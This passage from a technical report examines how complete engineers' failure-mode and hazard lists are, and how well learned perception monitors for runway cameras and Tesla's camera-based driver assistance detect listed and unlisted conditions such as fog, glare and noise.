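| Share of estimated total found by contractor 2 | 48.9% | 87.5% |

At the midpoint, more than half of contractor 1's hazards were missing from contractor 2's log. Some of the mismatches came from differences between the two designs, but others look like omissions. Only one team had listed excessive vibration, and only one had listed inadequate ventilation. Both teams had experienced safety engineers and spent similar amounts of time on related tasks, so a lack of skill or effort is not an obvious explanation.

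By the end, the estimate suggests that the teams had missed only about one hazard between them. That is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the two searches were independent. Both teams used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they were likely to find the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

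For example, suppose there are 60 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 38, and they have 32.6 in common. The formula then estimates a total of about 44, barely more than the roughly 43 the teams have found between them. In fact, they have missed about 17.

Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. One contractor listed "human error", while the other had three entries for stress, training and technical publications. If the second auditor had accepted only 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55, including nearly 4 hazards that both contractors missed. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that matching is subjective and that hazards that are easier to find can bias the result.

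The percentages do not apply directly to sensors, because a hazard log covers everything about a system that might hurt someone, including noise, toxic materials and poor training, whereas a sensor's FMEA covers the ways its parts and output can go wrong. Two analysts who work through the same parts list would probably agree more often, though not necessarily completely. According to a NASA research report quoted by ATSB, safety engineers often produce substantially different fault trees for the same system.

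Caseley and colleagues also report earlier measurements by Suokas, who compared several methods of finding industrial hazards. HAZOP's "validity", the share of the hazards in accident reports that it had identified, was 71%. Checking a list against accident reports comes closer to testing it against reality than checking it against another list, but it still misses hazards that have not yet caused an accident. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

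### Failures that designers call impossible

Analysts also leave out failures that they consider impossible or that seem too strange to consider. Driscoll, the Honeywell engineer who criticised the label "not credible", gives several examples from aerospace and military electronics.

In May 2008, technicians were loading fuel for a space shuttle mission when its four control computers began to disagree, until each disagreed with all the others. None of them was faulty. The cause was a crack through a diode in a box that sent messages to all four. A diode normally lets current flow in only one direction, but the two halves of the cracked one acted as a capacitor, which stores charge. This distorted the strength of the signal, so some receivers could read the start of a message and others could not. Kopetz's fault-injection experiments also produced signals that receivers interpreted differently.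 Driscoll asks how many failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) consider one type of electrical part turning into another, as this diode did.

Another system had three redundant sets of electronics on separate aluminium trays inside one strong enclosure. A capacitor on one tray exploded, and pieces of its plastic casing went through the other two trays and disabled them. An analyst might well have listed capacitor failure, but the redundancy depended on the damage being confined to one tray.

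The third example involves "stuck", the most familiar entry on the vane's list. A customer assumed that digital signals would fail only by sticking at one value, and chose transformers, which do not pass a constant signal, to stop such faults from spreading between two boxes. In a laboratory test, a stuck input made a circuit repeatedly switch itself off and on, which turned the constant value into a rapidly alternating signal that could have disabled the second box. Driscoll's team had learned from experience to distrust the customer's assumption, so it had added a separate barrier against arbitrary noise.

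Driscoll argues that designers can't judge from experience what is impossible. Halfway through a 40-year career, a typical designer has spent less than 5,000 hours working directly with real systems. By the 3/n rule, seeing no failure in 5,000 hours rules out only rates above about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Safety-critical systems usually have to meet limits between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, at least thousands of times lower.

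These cases are good evidence that lists based on engineers' intuition have gaps, but we can't tell from them how large the gaps are. Driscoll chose them because they were surprising and does not say how many ordinary failures occurred for each strange one. The cases also come from electronics, so they are more relevant to the computer that processes a vane's signal than to the fin and bearing.

### Faults that monitor tests left out

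A monitor's tests can also omit a failure mode that is on everyone's list. Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, in *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, discuss an earlier monitor for airspeed sensors that compares two mathematical models of the aircraft's motion. Its developers tested it on flight data with simulated faults but, according to Janakiraman and colleagues, did not consider drifting airspeeds or ones stuck at their last value. Both are among the four standard shapes, and Janakiraman and colleagues call them more realistic faults.

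They derive their test faults from the ways a pitot tube, the forward-facing probe that measures airspeed, can become blocked. If something completely blocks the opening that faces the airflow, the indicated speed rises as the aircraft climbs and falls as it descends. If all the pressure openings are blocked, the reading stays constant. One insect nest could therefore produce either a drift or a stuck reading, depending on which openings it covers. An engineer who lists only "blocked tube" could easily test one of these signals and omit the other.

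Faults that affect several sensors at once are harder to list. In *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*, Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2024) list known causes including ice, lightning, damage to the aircraft's nose and covers left on the probes. They note that these causes do not always produce the same pattern of errors, and that other causes may remain unidentified. Two of the four authors work at Airbus, so even people at an aircraft manufacturer accept that the list may be incomplete. They conclude that air data monitors need to generalise to new faults, which is also what developers want from a learned detector for a camera.

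### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful number would be the share of in-service failures with modes that engineers had listed beforehand, because it directly estimates assumption coverage. ATSB's data allow a rough estimate. Its investigators searched Qantas's maintenance records from 2003 to 2008 for events in which the A330's air data inertial reference units had reported faults, and found 119, including the three data-spike cases. If only those three had unlisted modes, such modes made up 2.5% of the events.

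Another 22 of the events appeared to be cases of "dozing", in which a unit stops sending data. The manufacturer investigated dozing and did not find its cause, but total loss of output was one of the ten listed conditions, and the units' monitoring detected it. So an unexplained cause can still produce a listed failure mode. The three data-spike cases were the only ones of the 119 that appeared to be undetected failures. The list may have covered more than 97% of the events but missed every one in which a unit sent wrong air data as valid.

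The 2.5% figure is uncertain because the search relied on fault messages, so it would have missed any failure that produced none, and because nobody knew exactly what had gone wrong inside the unit in most of the events. Qantas also had all three of the world's known data-spike cases, so the worldwide share must be much lower. Engineers confirmed roughly one failure per 11,500 to 19,600 hours on A330s and A340s between 2004 and 2008. At those rates, 128 million hours would produce about 6,500 to 11,000 failures, and three cases would be 0.03% to 0.05% of them. This estimate assumes all the other failures were of listed kinds, which nobody appears to have checked.

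A better study would start with the FMEA as it stood when the aircraft entered service. Two engineers would independently compare it with a large sample of later failures, using rules set in advance for what counts as a match. They would also record whether the monitor detected each failure, since an unlisted failure that triggers an alarm is much less dangerous than one that does not.

The main obstacle is poor records. Manufacturers usually learn about a failure only if the airline removes the unit and sends it back, and airlines' databases often don't record which individual unit was involved. Driscoll estimates that 90% of failures are temporary and that those units never go back. The data-spike failure was temporary too, since the unit worked normally after it was switched off and on again. ATSB therefore recommends that service records for safety-critical units include every reported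 problem, even if the unit was not removed.

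## How perception monitors perform on listed and unlisted conditions

A long service record can show how much a vane's failure-mode list left out. Learned perception monitors have no comparable record, so their developers rely on tests. Researchers have published many tests of perception monitors, but very few directly address whether a monitor that works in fog, glare and dirt will also work in conditions its developers did not test.

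### What the tests measure

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and distinguishes five kinds of input that can mislead a network. The runway examples here are invented.

| Kind of input | Runway example | Usual test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary input that the network gets wrong | A dry runway of a familiar type on a clear day | Images held back from training |
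| Novelty, meaning something outside the network's categories | A helipad, for a network that sorts images into runways and taxiways | Images from a second dataset, or categories left out of training |
| Covariate shift | Fog, glare or a noisy sensor | Artificial corruption of ordinary images, or a driving simulator |
| Semantic shift | A new style of marking | Mostly the same methods, although corrupting an image doesn't change its content |
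| Adversarial input | A pattern that someone painted on the tarmac to fool the network | Images altered by a known attack |

Ferreira and colleagues compare these tests to fault injection, and here too testers can inject only what they have thought of.

Testers can count a rejection as correct if the image was unfamiliar or if the network's answer was wrong, and the results may look very different even on the same images. For example, Dario and colleagues built a simple out-of-distribution detector for runway images. It rejected 79% of images with a medium level of artificial fog, so it missed 21% when scored on detecting fog. When scored on detecting the network's errors, it missed 24% of the images the network got wrong and wrongly rejected 79% of those the network got right.

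Ferreira and colleagues recommend grading monitors on how well they detect the network's errors. They note that detectors based on the network's confidence have shown promise at finding unfamiliar inputs but seem to do worse at finding errors. Fog is a partial exception for the runway camera because it lies outside the operating domain, so an operator would want the monitor to reject foggy images even when the network is right.

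Three measures express a monitor's benefit and cost as shares of all images:

- Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability loss is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

Suppose a network gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor rejects 50 of those and 80 of the 800 the network gets right. The safety gain is 5%, the residual hazard 15% and the availability loss 8%. The monitor misses 75% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 10%. If developers improve the network until it gets only 20 images wrong, a monitor with the same miss and false alarm rates will reject 5 wrong images and 98 correct ones. Better networks therefore need monitors with much lower false alarm rates.

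Counting images in this way treats all errors as equally serious. Some researchers instead run the same simulated journey with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. Ferreira and colleagues describe one such experiment on aircraft taxiing, in which the monitors prevented every runway departure the network would have caused. They also cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on separate images had missed.

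Good results in one test have often not carried over to another. According to Ferreira and colleagues, several detectors performed unsatisfactorily in a 2021 benchmark even though their original papers had reported good results. Most of the out-of-distribution detectors in the benchmark had many misses and false alarms when judged on detecting the network's errors.

### Three monitors on runway images

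Dario and colleagues provide the most relevant recent figures. Alongside their out-of-distribution detector, they tested two other monitors:

- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the permitted range for an approach. It can't check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records.
- The feature monitor examines numbers from the network's last layer before the output. The team recorded these numbers for correct detections in training and enclosed them in a set of boxes. The monitor rejects a new detection if its numbers fall outside the boxes.

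These are the results on 2,212 ordinary test images, converted from the team's safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

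Together, the three monitors catch nearly half of the errors but reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the error rate among accepted images is only slightly lower than in the full set. The feature monitor alone achieves most of that improvement while rejecting about a quarter as many images. The comparison slightly understates the value of the operating-domain monitor, whose job includes rejecting images from positions where nobody should use the system. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

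The team then applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels of severity. It had set both image-based monitors using training images alone, so all 15 versions were new to them. Here are seven, with the uncorrupted images for comparison:

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Out-of-distribution: errors caught | Out-of-distribution: correct images rejected | Feature: errors caught | Feature: correct images rejected |
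| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Fog, small | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Fog, large | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Defocus blur, large | 62% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Random noise, small | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Random noise, large | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

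The out-of-distribution detector's success depends on the type and severity of corruption the tester picks. It catches every error under random noise but only about one in six under medium frosted blur, even though the network makes more errors under that blur than under small noise. It catches 96% of errors in heavy fog and 37% in light fog, so a developer who tested only heavy fog would overestimate how well it works in light fog.

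As on ordinary images, the monitor hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In all 15 versions, the share of errors it catches is within 7 percentage points of the share of correct answers it rejects. It responds to how much the image has changed, and it catches nearly all the errors only when it rejects nearly everything.

The feature monitor does better than random rejection under 10 of the 15 corruptions, including every level of brightness and fog. Under the other five, it rejects correct images more often than wrong ones, and it does worst under heavy noise. A likely reason is that it examines the boxes the network draws, and if noise stops the network from finding the runway, there may be no box to examine. This is the "missed runway" error from the list of wrong outputs, and a test on brightness and fog would give little warning of it.

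The ranking of the two monitors therefore changes between shifts. The feature monitor separates wrong answers from right ones better than the out-of-distribution detector on ordinary images and under 11 of the corruptions, but worse under heavy defocus blur and all three levels of noise. The out-of-distribution detector catches more errors in every condition except medium frosted blur, where the difference is too small to mean much. A developer who compared the monitors only on fog could easily choose the wrong one for noise.

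This is a single experiment on synthetic images, with a deliberately simple detector and one threshold for each monitor. A better detector might vary less. Still, the results count against assuming that a monitor that works under one corruption will work under another.

### Tuning on some shifts and testing on others

In a stronger experiment, developers would tune a monitor on some kinds of shift and test it on others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance of a neural network often comes down to evaluation on held-out data. Held-out images normally show the same conditions as the training set.

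There seem to be few published experiments with held-out shifts for camera and lidar monitors, and apparently none for runway images. The closest evidence comes from outlier exposure, which helped image classifiers with most new kinds of object but not with familiar objects that looked different.

Theory also gives a reason to expect tuning to help less, or even do harm, on shifts the developer did not anticipate. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a narrow measure detects the anticipated shift well but may miss others, while a broad one covers more shifts but is less sensitive to each. Its experiments use data such as the output of a clinical note-taking program, but the bell-curve example from Li and colleagues can be extended to show the same trade-off.

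In that example, normal readings centre on 0 and the developer expects abnormal ones to centre on 2. The last column adds a shift in the other direction, which the developer did not expect. Both detectors have a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Detector | Catches abnormal readings centred on 2 (listed) | Catches abnormal readings centred on −2 (unlisted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects only high values | 64% | About 0.01% |
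| Rejects extreme values on both sides | 52% | 52% |

The tuned detector performs best in the listed test but is almost useless in the unlisted one. Real shifts are rarely exact opposites, so this is close to a worst case. It shows that the same choice can improve a detector's score on listed conditions and make it fail on unlisted ones.

Other recent experiments did not hold out shifts in this way, but they also found that performance depends on the condition. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) trained three image classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. One statistical test detected the change reliably even with the smallest group of images tried, while others needed more. The same detector's behavior could vary with the classifier and the new dataset. These detectors examine groups of images, so they are poorly suited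 to rejecting a single bad frame on approach.

In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution detector caught more errors as fog thickened, but severity can also have the opposite effect. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The alarm compares the model's explanation of a clean image with its explanation of a degraded copy. Under mild noise it caught 78.7% of unsafe events, with a false alarm rate of 4.1%, but under severe degradation missed events became the main problem. A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy scene, so it could not use this alarm as it stands.

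One response is to estimate the monitored network's current performance. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that an object detector with a fixed confidence threshold has different miss and false alarm rates under blur, noise and fog, and trains a monitor to predict those rates from the current images. An operator could use these predictions to raise the threshold or stop using the system. But the monitor learns from conditions that its developers prepared, so its accuracy under an unlisted condition is again uncertain.

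Some developers report success on new scenes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that its anomaly monitor reliably identified scenes with unfamiliar objects or behaviour. However, that evaluation was qualitative, and without a miss rate or a false alarm rate it is weak support for a coverage claim. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out a more demanding test. It checks whether a driving network makes more errors when its internal state is unusual, and compares this signal with monitors trained directly on past failures. It then checks whether access to the internal state adds anything to a good monitor that works without it. Applying this audit to shifts that the developers had not used would come close to showing how well monitors perform on unlisted conditions.

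### Glare, fog and dust in the Tesla investigation

The best-documented case from public roads involves conditions that were easy to foresee. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

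The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings so far. The investigation now covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA names glare and airborne obscurants among these conditions, and Electrek (2026) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

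Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, so it would probably have left most of the crashes unchanged.

Glare, fog and dust would be on any reasonable hazard list for a car camera. CV-HAZOP's grid covers light and airborne particles, and Czarnecki's catalogue includes sun glare and severe fog. Listing a condition therefore does not ensure that a monitor will detect it, or detect it in time. But the case is weak evidence about how often such monitors fail, because a successful warning usually leaves no crash to investigate. Nine crashes can't be turned into a miss rate without knowing how often the system met these conditions and responded well. There may also have been more crashes, because NHTSA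 says limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

It is also unclear how much of the detection system is learned. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the size of their training datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification thresholds, and counts of correct and incorrect decisions. These questions suggest that at least part of the system is trained. They do not establish which version was running in each crash, which NHTSA asks about separately.

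Tesla could have set a threshold high to avoid needless braking, or the software could have recognised glare but warned the driver too late, so the cause might not be a failure to recognise the condition. NHTSA asks how changes that reduced false alarms affected missed detections, and how much time passed between an obscured view, its recognition and the alert. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A test that records only whether the monitor eventually raised an alarm would miss these problems.

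One request is for a list of the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Tesla could use a good answer to warn drivers about those conditions or to stop drivers from using FSD in them. But Tesla can only name weaknesses it knows about, so the answer would cover the known unsafe scenarios, in ISO 21448's terms, and omit the unknown ones.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek, this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. Tesla's answers to the agency's information requests were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September but kept the August date for the questions about unrecognised conditions, training data and detection logic.

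As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a defect finding, a recall or the end of the investigation, and Tesla's answers do not seem to be public. They may stay confidential. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, and in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) Tesla asked for similar protection for data on eight incidents.

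### A trial with hidden conditions

An independent laboratory could directly measure the difference between a monitor's performance on listed and unlisted conditions. It would choose a wide range of shifts, publish some and keep the rest secret. The developers could use the published shifts however they liked, but would have to hand over the finished monitor, with its thresholds fixed, before the laboratory tested it on the hidden ones. For a runway camera, the published shifts might include fog, low sun and sensor noise, while the hidden ones might include unusual markings, a half-resurfaced runway and glare from wet tarmac.

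For each condition, the laboratory would report how many errors the monitor missed and how many images it rejected that the perception system had handled correctly, and compare both with random rejection at the same rate. Otherwise, a monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would look excellent. Testing several monitors would also show whether those that did best on published shifts also did best on hidden shifts.

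The miss rate on hidden shifts would provide an estimate of the share of unlisted failures that a monitor detects, which is the hardest term in the coverage formula to measure. Suppose 6% of errors have unlisted causes, and the monitor catches 95% of the errors with listed causes. It then misses 5.3% of all errors if it catches 90% of the unlisted ones, and 9.5% if it catches only 20% of them.

The laboratory would need to test many conditions, not just many images. Ten thousand photographs of one unusual marking give a precise result for that marking but little evidence about other unexpected conditions. If a monitor passed the tests for all 59 hidden conditions chosen at random from a large collection, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the monitor would fail on no more than about 5% of the collection.

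The collection is the weak point because the laboratory's staff, like the developers, can include only conditions they have imagined. They could reduce this problem by adding recordings from real flights made after the developers had handed over the monitor. Some of those flights would encounter conditions that neither side had listed, though the rarest would still take years to appear. Once the developers learn the results, they can also tune the monitor to the hidden conditions, so the laboratory would need new ones for every later version.
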